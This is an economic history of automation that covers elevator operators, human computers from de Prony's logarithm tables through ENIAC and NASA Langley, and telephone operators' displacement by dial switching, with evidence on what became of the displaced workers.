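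Few records show what happened to the operators afterwards. At 9 per cent a year, many owners could have cut their staff just by not replacing people who left or retired, but the Empire State Building's plan shows that others didn't wait for people to leave. Some operators may have become doormen or porters, since the same union represented those workers, but there is little evidence. Older operators and injured veterans probably had the most trouble finding other work.

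### Simplicity, safety and trust

The operator's job lasted because coordinating many elevators was harder than running one. Almost anyone could learn to run an elevator in a few hours, but no machine could manage twenty of them in a rush hour before about 1950. The number of operators kept rising for twenty years after 1930, even though nearly all of their individual tasks had been automated by then. A forecaster who looked only at a list of those tasks in 1930 might have expected the job to end within a few years.

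Safety concerns gave the job only limited protection. Otis was already advertising its controls as "safer and surer than human hands and heads" in 1926, and accident records partly supported the claim. The danger of closing doors may have kept operators in busy buildings until engineers built a better door in 1948. After that, nobody seems to have insisted on keeping operators just to have someone to blame for accidents.

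Passengers missed having somebody in charge. In 1963 some young women in New York refused to board an empty elevator and waited until half a dozen people were inside. They were afraid of other passengers rather than the machine, although there were no police figures to show that crime had risen. Owners didn't bring the operators back, but some installed television cameras and had a doorman watch the screens in the lobby.

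Where operators remain, their job is usually something other than running the elevator. A few still drive historic manual cars, but attendants at the Churchill Downs racecourse in Kentucky give directions and discreetly check wristbands, according to Elevator World. New York's transport authority automated the elevators at five deep subway stations in the 1970s but kept attendants to reassure passengers. The authority has tried several times to remove or reassign them, and passengers, politicians and the union have objected. About two dozen attendants remained when it announced its plan to reassign them.

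## Human computers: how difficult work was automated

Many human computers had degrees in mathematics, and some of their calculations had once occupied leading scientists. Yet electronic machines replaced these workers in the 1950s and 1960s, when elevator operators were also losing their much simpler jobs.

Human computers were replaceable because mathematicians had learned, over two centuries, to split a hard calculation into steps so simple that the people doing them didn't need to understand the whole.

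### From a comet to a workshop

The historian David Alan Grier starts the story with Halley's comet, according to the MAA's review of his book *When Computers Were Human*. In 1757 and 1758, Alexis Clairaut, Joseph Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute worked out in Paris when the comet would next pass the Sun. Jupiter and Saturn pull the comet off course, and no formula gives their combined effect exactly, so the three divided its path into small steps and calculated the planets' pull at each one. Their date was wrong by just over a month, The Christian Science Monitor reports, for an orbit that takes about 76 years.

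That was still a job for experts, and Gaspard de Prony, who ran the French land-survey office in the 1790s, had too few of them for the much larger calculation he faced. The Revolution had introduced a new unit of angle, a hundredth of a right angle, and Peaucelle (2012) explains that this required new mathematical tables. De Prony divided the staff into three groups, an idea he credited to Adam Smith's description of a pin factory.

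The English mathematician Charles Babbage described the arrangement in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people with some advanced mathematics used these to calculate starting numbers. Another 60 to 80 people filled in the tables by adding and subtracting. Babbage wrote that nine tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more.

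Babbage concluded that employers could divide mental work just as they divided manual work, and pay for expensive skills only at the steps that needed them. Dividing the work this way also meant that a machine that could only add could replace more than four fifths of de Prony's staff.

### How adding replaces algebra

Suppose a table has to list the values of x² + x + 41, which Babbage used to demonstrate his calculating machine. Somebody who knows algebra works out the first row below, and the people who fill in the remaining rows only have to add.

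| x | Value | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 71 | 12 | 2 |

In the first row, 41 plus 2 gives the next value, 43, and 2 plus 2 gives the next first difference, 4, so the table can be extended without squaring anything. The method works for any quadratic ax² + bx + c because the step from one value to the next is 2ax + a + b, which grows by 2a each time x increases by 1.

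A polynomial closely approximates logarithms over a short range, even though the differences between them never become constant. *Tables du cadastre, volume 1b* (Roegel, 2011) reconstructs de Prony's logarithms of the numbers from 10,000 to 25,000, to 14 decimal places. Exact values appear once every 200 numbers, and four to six levels of differences are used to fill the gaps. Skilled people therefore had to supply only one logarithm in 200, and people who could add supplied the rest.

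Babbage designed a machine, the difference engine, to do these additions, but gave up on it after the British government had spent about £17,000. Roegel notes that even the table of logarithms Babbage published in 1827 was calculated by hand. So by the 1820s a machine could in principle have replaced de Prony's adders. People like them kept their jobs for more than a century longer, probably because they cost much less than thousands of accurately cut gears.

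### The Mathematical Tables Project

Observatories ran computing offices throughout the nineteenth century. The one at Greenwich organised its calculations like a factory, according to The New Atlantis. But the most extreme division of labour came in New York in 1938, during the Depression. The Works Progress Administration, a federal agency that created jobs for the unemployed, wanted a large indoor project, as Grier explains in MAA's *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, and chose to make mathematical tables.

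The project's staff numbered about 450 at its peak, according to *Prehistory*, a history by the US standards institute NIST. The chief mathematician, Gertrude Blanch, had a doctorate but had been unable to find work as a mathematician. Other employers wouldn't hire many of the project's mathematicians because they were women, Jewish, black or disabled, according to Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005).

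Blanch's committee planned each calculation and wrote worksheets for the others to follow. Most workers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two people did all the division. Many didn't understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive numbers in black pencil and negative ones in red. A sign on the wall said that black plus black made black and red plus red made red. If a sum mixed the colours, they handed the sheet to another group.

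The project published 37 volumes of good quality. It shows that most of the people producing an advanced table needed to know little mathematics. It doesn't show that dividing the work so finely was the cheapest method, because the agency's purpose was to employ people, and a smaller staff with more calculating machines might have cost less.

### The path of a shell

Armies had a more urgent need for calculation. A firing table was a small booklet that told a gun crew what angle to use for a given distance, allowing for conditions such as wind and temperature, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed*. To make one, somebody had to calculate the paths of many shells. Bullynck (2015), in *Programming men and machines*, gives the equations:

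x″ = −F·x′

y″ = −F·y′ − g

Here x is the distance the shell has travelled, y is its height, one dash means speed, two dashes mean acceleration, and g is gravity. F is air resistance, which depends on the shell's speed, height and shape. Its values came partly from experiments, so there was no neat formula to solve.

During the First World War, the astronomer Forest Ray Moulton introduced a method that calculated a shell's path in short steps. Ordinary artillerymen found the mathematics too hard, so in the early 1920s officers rewrote it as instructions for filling in two forms. The computer took a speed from one form, looked up its logarithm, added it to other logarithms and used the sum to look up the answer. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the original numbers, so the computer did hardly any arithmetic except addition. If physicists measured air resistance more accurately,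 the computer received a new table and carried on as before.

In the Second World War, the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory recruited about 200 women for this work, some of them based at the University of Pennsylvania. Several later described it in Fritz's *The Women of ENIAC*. Kathleen McNulty had a mathematics degree but had never learned the step-by-step method. A textbook didn't help much, and she understood the job only after somebody demonstrated each step on the worksheets. When mathematics graduates ran out, the laboratory hired other graduates, including Marie Bierstein, who had studied French and Spanish, and then people straight from high school who were good at mathematics. Lila Todd, a supervisor, said this was very successful.

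Accounts differ on how hard the work was. In *When Computers Were Women*, Light (1999) argues that it took a high level of mathematical skill and that employers undervalued it because women did it. Herman Goldstine, the officer who oversaw the Pennsylvania group, later called computing "subhuman" because it used so few human abilities. The laboratory's success with less qualified recruits suggests that the routine part didn't need a degree, but these recruits first took classes, which Todd stressed they needed.

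### What mistakes cost, and how computers caught them

Mistakes in tables could kill people. Navigators once found their longitude by measuring the Moon's position against the stars. The Moon moves about half a degree an hour while the Earth turns 15 degrees, so any error in a table of the Moon's position became about 30 times larger in the ship's longitude. Near the equator, an error of a sixtieth of a degree could mean that a ship was 30 nautical miles from where its captain thought it was. An error in a firing table could cause shells to fall on friendly troops, and a wrong figure from a wind tunnel could mislead aircraft designers.

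Employers dealt with this risk by paying for checks, the simplest of which was to do the work twice. *Remarks on the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometrical Tables*, a nineteenth-century paper on de Prony's project, describes a volume of logarithms to 28 places, each calculated twice independently. If two people each get one figure in 100 wrong, and their mistakes are independent, both will get the same figure wrong only one time in 10,000. But if they share a faulty worksheet, they may both reach the same wrong answer.

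Differences provide another check. If someone copies 53 as 54 in the table above, the second differences around it become 3, 0 and 3 instead of 2, 2 and 2, which shows where the mistake is. An error in the additions does more damage because it grows. Writing 7 instead of 6 in the row for x = 2 makes the next value wrong by 1, the one after by 2, and the value for x = 200 by 198. De Prony's exact values limited this damage, since each column had to agree with the next exact value after 200 numbers.

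The women calculating shell paths checked their results every four lines with Simpson's rule, another way of estimating the same total. At Iowa State's statistical laboratory, Mary Clem, who had only a high-school education, invented "zero checks", sums that came to zero if the figures were right.

So serious mistakes created extra work for human computers but didn't make them harder to replace. Most of the checks were arithmetic too, and a machine that made fewer mistakes would save employers some of the checking as well as the calculation.

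### The women at Langley

The Langley laboratory in Virginia belonged to NACA, the government agency for aviation research that became NASA in 1958. Its engineers did their own calculations until 1935, when the laboratory set up a pool of five women to do them. According to a 1942 document described in McLennan and Gainer's history for NASA (2012), the human computers did more in a morning than an engineer alone could finish in a day. By 1946 Langley had trained about 400 women as computers.

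Most had at least a bachelor's degree, but the civil service classed them as "subprofessional". A junior computer started at $1,440 a year, while men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers at $2,600. The job still paid some of them much more than teaching had. Rowena Becker had earned $550 a year as a teacher in North Carolina.

In the 1940s, Langley began hiring black women with degrees and put them in a separate section, the West Area Computers. They did the same work as the white women but had to use separate toilets and cafeteria tables. They also had to take a chemistry course before starting, even if, like Miriam Mann, they already had a chemistry degree. NASA began to abolish its segregated facilities, including West Computing, in 1958, according to the National Park Service's *Places of Hidden Figures*.

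The computers at Langley read air pressures from photographs of liquid-filled tubes, ran the figures through desk calculators and plotted the results. Smithsonian magazine's *"Hidden Figures" and Human Computers* (2018) emphasises that this took judgement, for instance in smoothing uneven data. Some computers wrote handbooks or shared the authorship of research reports. Because Langley's computers did more than add, they are a tougher test than the Mathematical Tables Project of the idea that difficulty protects a job.

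### The first electronic machines

By 1942 the Ballistic Research Laboratory couldn't keep up with demand for firing tables. At one point it had more than 100 women students working on them, but its backlog still grew, according to *Before the ENIAC* (Polachek, 1997). The laboratory also used differential analyzers, which were mechanical devices that solved equations. In June 1943 the Army paid the University of Pennsylvania to develop ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer.

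The table shows how long each method took to calculate a 60-second flight, using figures from Weik (1961), in *The ENIAC Story*.

| Method | Time | Speed relative to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a desk calculator | 20 hours | 1 |
| Differential analyzer | 15 minutes | 80 |
| ENIAC | 30 seconds | 2,400 |

The University of Pennsylvania says a person needed 12 hours, which would make ENIAC 1,440 times as fast. According to Bullynck, the analyzer was about 50 times as fast as hand calculation, not counting setup time, but less accurate. That helps explain why the laboratory kept hiring people after it had the analyzers.

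ENIAC was also slow to set up. Programmers had to connect cables and set switches by hand, and Weik says preparing a new problem took weeks. If it took three 40-hour weeks, 100 people with desk calculators could have finished 600 trajectories before ENIAC was ready to start. ENIAC would then have needed five hours to compute the same 600. People were therefore still the better choice for small or unusual jobs. The machine was also unreliable at first, mostly because its vacuum tubes failed. The U.S. Army Ordnance Corps' *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961) says ENIAC's checking routine alone took about eight hours.

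Developing ENIAC cost $486,804, enough to pay about 340 of Langley's junior human computers for a year. Later machines were faster, and the Army switched ENIAC off in October 1955 because it cost far more to run than they did.

Human computers worked alongside machines for decades. The laboratory hired Homé McAllister to calculate firing tables by hand in July 1946, five months after ENIAC's public unveiling. IBM began selling its 701 computer in 1952, and machines were doing nearly all large calculations by the 1960s, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Langley acquired a Bell computer in 1947 but still had human computers in the 1970s. Their work had changed by then. Christine Darden, whom Langley hired as a computer in 1967, spent part of her time programming.

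### Katherine Johnson's check

Electronic computers calculated the path for John Glenn's flight in February 1962, which made him the first American to orbit the Earth. Before the flight, Glenn asked for Katherine Johnson, a mathematician who had started in the West Area section, to repeat the calculation by hand. His request is good evidence that trust in machines lagged behind their abilities, since electronic computers had been calculating trajectories for 16 years.

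Glenn's reliance on Johnson is weaker evidence that distrust of computers saved jobs. Johnson had left the computing pool years earlier and was already working on spaceflight, so Glenn was relying on her reputation rather than on the occupation. Checking one flight also took far less labour than calculating every flight by hand. The ENIAC programmers had also used people to check a machine in 1945, when Marlyn Wescoff and Ruth Lichterman calculated one trajectory by hand so that the team could compare the machine's steps with theirs. Each time the answers agreed, there was less reason to pay for another check.

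### What happened to the computers

The best-known computers became programmers. The laboratory chose six women, about 3 per cent of its wartime recruits, to run ENIAC. Goldstine remembered picking the six best, but the women's accounts suggest it was more like chance. Todd recalled that supervisors had to nominate people they could spare and couldn't put themselves forward. Jean Bartik was the second reserve, and got a place because one woman wouldn't give up a nice apartment and another was on holiday.

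Bartik later programmed the BINAC and UNIVAC I computers, according to the American Physical Society article *December 1945*. Betty Holberton wrote pioneering software for sorting data and worked in computing until 1983. But Fritz found that most of the women he wrote about left work after marrying. Only Holberton and Todd had long, largely continuous careers in computing, though three others returned after raising children.

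Some of the women at Langley also moved up. Dorothy Vaughan, who had led the West Area section, learned to program. Mary Jackson became NASA's first black engineer in 1958, after getting special permission to take classes at a white institution, according to National Geographic's *NASA's West Area Computers*. Darden grew frustrated at the lack of promotion, transferred to research on sonic booms and eventually earned a doctorate in engineering.

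These stories don't show what usually happened. Fritz relied on ten women's memories from half a century earlier, and people with successful careers were probably easier to find. Nobody seems to have counted how many of Langley's 400 trainees became programmers or engineers. Even less is known about the hundreds of people who did additions for the Mathematical Tables Project. The project could employ them because it divided the calculations into simple steps, but doing those steps taught them very little mathematics, so few of them could have moved straight into programming.

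Many wartime human computers lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to machines. The government dropped most of its wartime research projects in 1945, before ENIAC was in regular use. Light reports that by 1946, men back from military service had taken most of the open computing jobs at the National Bureau of Standards. Programming was more open to women, at least at first. In the History channel article *Coding Used to Be a Woman's Job*, the historian Janet Abbate says the postwar boom created more computing jobs than there were qualified people.

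### More calculation but no computers

Demand for calculation grew enormously as its price fell. In 1950, ENIAC's programmers joked that it could make a 24-hour weather forecast in 25 hours. One person with a desk calculator would have needed about 30 working years to do the same calculations, if ENIAC's advantage over people was the same as for trajectories. The growth in demand didn't save human computers' jobs, because machines had taken over all the arithmetic.

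The new work was in programming. Managers gave it to women partly because they expected it to be clerical, but it was difficult. The six ENIAC programmers had to learn the machine from its wiring diagrams, and could eventually trace a fault almost to the individual vacuum tube. More than a million Americans now develop software. Programming employs far more people than human computing, the occupation it replaced, ever did, though most of them never had the earlier job.

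### Division and difficulty

Marc Weber of the Computer History Museum writes in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* (2021) that some "high" intellectual work turned out to be much easier to mechanise than most people had imagined. The history of hand calculation helps to explain why. Bullynck discusses a 1949 report from the Army's laboratory that gives three conditions for putting a problem on a machine, none of which concerns how difficult the mathematics looked. Somebody had to be able to reduce the problem to elementary operations, it had to fit within the machine's capacity, and it had to be repetitive enough to justify the preparation.

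Difficulty did protect the mathematicians who decided how to divide the work, but only because nobody knew how to turn that planning into a routine. The 1949 report says that a person still had to devise the method of solution, and people like Blanch had never reduced that part of their job to a worksheet. If somebody had found a way, their doctorates would not have protected them, just as mathematics degrees did not protect the computers at Langley.

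Dividing the work wasn't enough to automate it, however. De Prony's workshop shows that an occupation can be ready for a machine well over a century before anybody builds one at a reasonable price. Arithmetic is also unusually easy to check, which let employers split a calculation among hundreds of strangers. A manager who split up a teacher's or a diplomat's work in the same way might not find out for years that it was no longer being done well.

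A job that nobody has broken into steps could also be less safe from automation than this history suggests, because a machine that learns from examples may not need the work divided first.

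## Telephone operators: why replacement took decades and what happened to the workers

Machines for connecting telephone calls existed for thirty years before AT&T began to use them, and AT&T then took almost sixty more to install them everywhere. Mathematicians had needed two centuries to learn how to divide up hand calculation, but connecting a call was fairly simple work, so the delay must have had other causes.

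Telephone operators also provide the best evidence on who is harmed when machines take over a job. Few records show what became of most elevator operators or human computers, but Feigenbaum and Gross traced more than 27,000 telephone operators from one census to the next.

### How operators and machines connected a call

In a manual system, every telephone line in an area ran to a switchboard at the local exchange, which served up to about 10,000 subscribers. When somebody wanted to make a call, a lamp lit in front of an operator, who asked for the number. Sometimes she could plug a cord straight into the other person's line. More often she passed the call to a second operator, who rang the other person and completed the connection. In a city with many exchanges, a third operator might link the caller's exchange to the other person's.

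Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, report that at busy times the operator who answered callers might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour, and the operator who completed the connections might handle 800 to 1,000. The first operator also timed the call and wrote the ticket for the customer's bill. Other operators set up long-distance calls, looked up numbers or helped when a call failed.

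In an automatic exchange, callers dialled the number themselves. Each turn of the dial sent an electrical signal that moved a switch, called a selector, at the exchange. With four-digit numbers, the first digit could narrow 10,000 lines to 1,000, the second to 100, and the last two to a single line.

### From 1889 to 1978

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first automatic system in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and diverting Strowger's calls. A few of the small companies that competed with AT&T bought the equipment, especially for rural exchanges where it was hard to provide an operator day and night.

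AT&T began its own experiments with automatic equipment in 1902. Its early trial systems neither improved service nor saved much money, and automatic equipment did not match operators for speed and accuracy until about 1917. That year AT&T's engineers advised its regional companies to install dial service in large cities, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by up to 80 per cent. The first AT&T dial telephones went into use in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

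Dial service reached 32 per cent of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. The Depression slowed the conversion, and wartime limits on copper stopped it. AT&T converted its last exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978. Britain and Australia were just as slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

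### Why AT&T couldn't replace only the switchboard

The delay before 1919 was partly due to poor machines. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the rest happened because so much of AT&T's business relied on having an operator on the line. They think AI may meet similar obstacles.

In a city with several exchanges, a telephone number used to consist of the exchange's name and four digits. Callers could say the name to an operator but couldn't enter it on a dial that had only digits. AT&T eventually added letters to the dial so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. Dial service in large cities may not have been possible without this change.

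AT&T also had to find other staff to time calls and prepare bills. It had to give every customer a new telephone and directory, and sometimes put up a new building for the equipment. Manual and automatic exchanges had to be able to pass calls to each other. AT&T used newspapers, radio and cinemas to teach the public to dial, and regulators had to approve any change in prices. Preparing one exchange usually took two or three years, although the final switch from manual to dial took only a few minutes.

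Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why these connections matter. The company carries out several activities, such as billing and numbering, and each of them involves both switching and a task of its own. Automating switching saves α/2 on each activity, and automating the activity's own task saves another α/2. The company saves a further β if the two are both manual or both automatic, because they then fit together. If an activity costs 1 before any of these savings, its cost is:

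everything manual: 1 − β

only switching automatic: 1 − α/2

everything automatic: 1 − α − β

Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. The activity costs 0.85 if everything is manual, 0.90 if only switching is automatic and 0.65 if everything is automatic. Replacing only the operators would therefore raise the company's costs, even though the machine switches calls more cheaply than they do. Automating everything would cut costs by almost a quarter, but the company would first have to pay to convert every activity, which makes sense only if it has enough customers.

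Nobody has measured β for AT&T, so the model shows that such links could have delayed automation but not by how many years. The evidence that they did delay it comes mainly from company records of dozens of changes that AT&T had to make. The early adoption of Strowger's system by small companies is harder to explain this way, since they also had to bill customers and print directories. But a rural company with one exchange probably had much less to coordinate.

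The staffing changes fit the idea that AT&T had to reorganise more than its switchboards. In cities of up to 100,000 people, conversion reduced the number of women working as operators by about 36 per cent. (The paper's text gives the fall as "nearly 50%", but the estimate in its table is logarithmic and converts to 36 per cent.) Telephone companies in these cities took on more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers, but their total employment fell by about 23 per cent.

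Many operators remained because the machines connected only local calls. Companies still needed people for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and preferred experienced operators for this more complicated work. The share of telephone-company operators who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell from 68 per cent in 1920 to 28 per cent by 1940.

### Why large cities converted first

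AT&T knew how to convert an exchange by 1919, but converting all of its exchanges took another sixty years. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of this delay to the small size of many local telephone systems.

If a system has Q subscribers, the number of pairs who might want to talk to each other is:

Q(Q − 1)/2

A town with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible connections, while a city with 45 times as many subscribers has just over a billion, about 2,000 times as many. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual switching grows with the number of possible connections, so automation saves far more in a city than in a town.

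The dates of conversion fit this well. The table groups nearly 3,000 American cities and towns by when they first got dial service.

| First conversion | Number of cities | Average adult population in 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| 1921–1925 | 62 | 116,820 |
| 1926–1930 | 114 | 43,870 |
| 1931–1935 | 67 | 18,410 |
| 1936–1940 | 60 | 9,140 |
| After 1940 | 2,660 | 4,060 |

By 1940, 98 per cent of the fifty largest cities in the data had at least some dial service, compared with 7 per cent of those outside the largest 500.

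The assumption that costs rose with the number of possible connections is too strong if taken literally. An operator's work depends mostly on the calls people make, and people in a city of a million don't each make a thousand times as many calls as people in a town of a thousand. If the assumption were right, telephone companies would have needed more staff per call as their networks grew. Instead, the industry's employees per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, while the number of telephones grew fivefold and operators still connected nearly every call by hand.

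That national average could hide rising costs in the largest cities, where a call often passed through two or three operators and each had more exchange names and switchboard positions to learn. Hiring was also a problem. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, and an internal memo in 1930 warned that if AT&T kept growing at the same rate, it would soon need most of the young women in American cities. These problems also made automation more valuable in cities than in towns, so the general explanation holds even without the formula.

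Wages seem to have mattered less in AT&T's choice of where to automate than in Nissan's use of robots or the automation of the Empire State Building's elevators. AT&T cited rising pay in its records as a reason to automate. But among cities of similar size, those where more young women already had jobs were no more likely to convert, even though operators were presumably harder to find there.

AT&T's monopoly is another possible explanation, since a company with few competitors has less reason to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation gave AT&T a reason to invest, because it could use the cost of new equipment to justify higher prices. They also point out that Britain and Australia, with different institutions, took about as long. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries and also faced little competition, so the comparison is weak evidence against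 the monopoly explanation. Competition might have sped up conversion, or it might have split each city's customers among several companies too small to afford it.

### How quickly the jobs disappeared

Operators lost their jobs abruptly when their cities switched to dial service, but national totals don't show this. The number of operators nationwide still rose during the 1920s, even though almost a third of AT&T's telephones had dial service by 1930, because growth in calls made up for the jobs lost in those cities.

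Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that converted to dial at different times to separate the effect of the machines from the growth of the network. They collected the dates from AT&T's archives and from 26,000 pages of local newspapers, which usually reported conversions because readers needed to know when to start dialling. Some of the differences in timing were close to accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, didn't get it until March 1939.

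Feigenbaum and Gross's main sample contains 2,845 cities with populations of up to 100,000 in 1920, of which 261 converted before the 1940 census. Cities of this size usually converted all at once. For each city that converted, they measured the change from before to after conversion and subtracted the change over the same years in cities that hadn't converted. Because larger cities converted earlier, they also allowed for different trends in cities of different sizes. Before conversion, employment among young women had been changing in much the same way in both groups, which makes the comparison more convincing.

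After conversion, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. The study focuses on this group because AT&T hired few others, and employed no black operators until after 1940.

The lost jobs were about 2 per cent of all the jobs these young women held in a typical city, but turnover was high, so many more women worked as operators over the years than at any one time. An exchange with 100 operators that replaces 40 a year may employ over 400 different women in a decade. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14 per cent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point, so conversion closed a common way into work.

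### What later generations did instead

Women who reached working age after their city converted were about as likely to have a job as they would have been otherwise. Conversion reduced the share of all young women working as operators by 0.66 percentage points, but its estimated effect on the share with any job was a rise of 0.03 points.

This is the study's most encouraging result, but it is imprecise. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, so it is still just possible that every lost operator job left one more young woman without work. The study's evidence on which jobs women took makes that less likely. The table shows how the percentage of working women in each job changed after conversion.

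| Job | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Restaurant worker | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.12 | +0.11 |

Many women seem to have taken restaurant or office jobs instead of becoming operators. Some of these shares would have risen even if the would-be operators had stayed at home, because they are percentages of working women. But every other job's share would then have risen in proportion to its size. Restaurant work would have gained only about 0.06 points across both age groups, but it gained about 0.8.

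For the youngest women these were often worse jobs. Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but waitresses earned less. After conversion, women aged 16 to 20 worked in occupations whose typical pay was about 2 per cent lower, while for those aged 21 to 25 it hardly changed. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in young women's wages, although their wage data are too limited to rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

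### Where the new jobs came from

Cheaper telephone calls don't explain the new jobs. AT&T usually raised its prices when it introduced dials, and Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. Telephone companies also didn't hire many of the young women for other work.

Their preferred explanation is that other employers found new uses for young women who would otherwise have become operators. Most of the extra secretarial jobs appeared in local industries that had not employed such workers before. For example, a doctor might hire a young woman as a stenographer to take notes on patients, when previously the telephone company would have hired her first.

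This is plausible, but Feigenbaum and Gross reach it partly by ruling out alternatives, and they didn't find the same pattern for restaurant work. Office work was also expanding nationwide for reasons unrelated to telephones, so employers elsewhere may have been ready to hire these women anyway. Lost jobs would be harder to replace if machines took over several growing occupations at once.

Young women also needed a healthy local economy to find other work. In the cities where the Depression was most severe at the start, their employment did fall after conversion. Cities that relied on manufacturing also seem to have adjusted less well, probably because factories there hired mostly men.

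### What happened to the operators themselves

Women who were already operators when their exchange converted did worse. They were hard to find again ten years later because many had married and changed their names. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach historical records to them. If a descendant had attached a woman's 1920 and 1930 census records to her page, the researchers could follow her under both names.

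In this way the researchers linked 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They compared most of these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, which helped separate the effects of losing an operator's job from other changes affecting working women in the same city. Women with descendants interested in genealogy aren't a random sample, so the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of women who were underrepresented.

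Many operators would have left within ten years even if their city had not converted to automatic switching. In cities that didn't convert, about 24% were still telephone-company operators a decade later, compared with about 16% in cities that did. The effect was larger for operators aged 26 or over, who were more likely to have made a career of the job. About 40% of them would have stayed without conversion, and conversion lowered that share by 12 to 14 percentage points.

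Many of these older women didn't find other work. Conversion left about 7 more in every 100 without a job ten years later, about half the number who lost an operator's job because of it. The estimates for younger operators are smaller and less certain. Only about 1 more operator in every 100 moved to a different job at a telephone company, and few found work on private switchboards in hotels or offices, even though those jobs were multiplying.

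Operators who were still working ten years later had often moved to lower-paying occupations, and conversion made this about 10 percentage points more likely. Those from converted cities were in occupations that typically paid about 5 per cent less than those of comparable operators from unconverted cities. These figures probably understate the losses, because Feigenbaum and Gross knew only each woman's occupation in both censuses, not her earnings, and so could not see months without work or a pay cut within the same occupation.

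A smaller survey shows some of what the census missed. In 1933 Ethel Best of the US Women's Bureau reported on 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some of them in other cities, and 33 had jobs elsewhere, mainly in shops, offices and on private switchboards. Many had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before. The other 27 had no reported job, though this was during the Depression, when jobs were unusually hard to find.

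The contrast with later generations is probably due to timing. A sixteen-year-old in a converted city could train as a typist from the start, whereas an operator of thirty-five had spent years learning a job that had just disappeared. AT&T did use temporary staff in the months before a conversion, and it could have limited layoffs by relying on the 40 per cent of operators who left each year, but those least likely to leave also had the most to lose.

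### What comparing cities can't show

These results compare converted cities with other cities, so they don't measure the effect on the country as a whole. They don't capture anything that affected all cities equally, such as any jobs that AT&T's savings might have created across the country.

Jobs that move between cities cause the opposite problem. Suppose an insurance company moves 100 typing jobs from an unconverted city to a converted one, where typists are now easier to find. One city loses 100 jobs and the other gains 100, so a comparison shows a difference of 200, although the national total hasn't changed. Some displaced operators also moved away, and if they competed for jobs in unconverted cities, the comparison would understate the harm. The effect was small, but the unconverted cities weren't completely unaffected.

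The main results also leave out the largest cities, where many operators worked. Feigenbaum and Gross found similar results when they analysed large cities separately, but they had to exclude New York. Local employers had to make up for the loss of about 2 per cent of one group's jobs, and the cities converted over many years. The results don't show how well cities would have coped if a much larger share of jobs had disappeared everywhere at once.

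### Losses from later technologies

Operators might have been unusually unlucky, so it helps to compare them with workers in many other occupations. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) used US tax and social security earnings records for people aged 25 to 55 between 1981 and 2016. Like Liu and colleagues, they measured technology by comparing patents with occupation descriptions. They counted a patent as labour-saving if it resembled an occupation's routine tasks. For instance, patents for automatic payment systems in car parks closely matched the routine tasks of parking attendants.

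Workers at the 90th percentile of exposure to labour-saving patents earned 2.2 to 2.9 per cent less over the next five years than workers at the median. For comparison, the Great Recession reduced average earnings growth over five years by about 5 percentage points. More than half of the exposed workers' loss came from those who changed employers and took a large pay cut, which suggests that a minority lost a great deal while many others lost little.

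The figures can't show whether telephone operators fared worse than these workers. The 5 per cent gap for operators is in the typical pay of their later occupations and excludes those who had stopped working, while Kogan and colleagues tracked actual earnings. Most local operator jobs also disappeared at once, whereas a worker highly exposed to patents might keep the same job throughout.

Age seems to matter differently in the two studies. Older operators were the most likely to be out of work, but labour-saving patents reduced earnings by similar amounts at all ages. This is partly because the studies covered different people. Kogan and colleagues included only people over 25 who worked fairly steadily, which left out anyone like the teenage operators who would soon have left to marry. Among operators still working ten years later, the fall in occupational pay was also no larger for the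 older ones.

A closer parallel is inventions that resembled workers' non-routine tasks, which Kogan and colleagues expected to help workers instead of replacing them. Employment grew in the affected occupations, and newcomers earned 2.4 to 4.1 per cent more relative to similar existing workers. But people already in those jobs earned 1 to 1.7 per cent less, and the losses were concentrated among older and better-paid workers, whose skills probably belonged to the previous technology. So existing workers can lose out even when their occupation is growing, much as hand-loom weavers did when cloth production boomed.

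Kogan and colleagues also found gains that a study of directly affected workers would miss. When an industry produced more important patents, its productivity rose and so did the earnings of its other workers. Their main estimates exclude these gains because they compare people within the same industry and year. Feigenbaum and Gross's comparison of cities likewise misses benefits that spread across the country.

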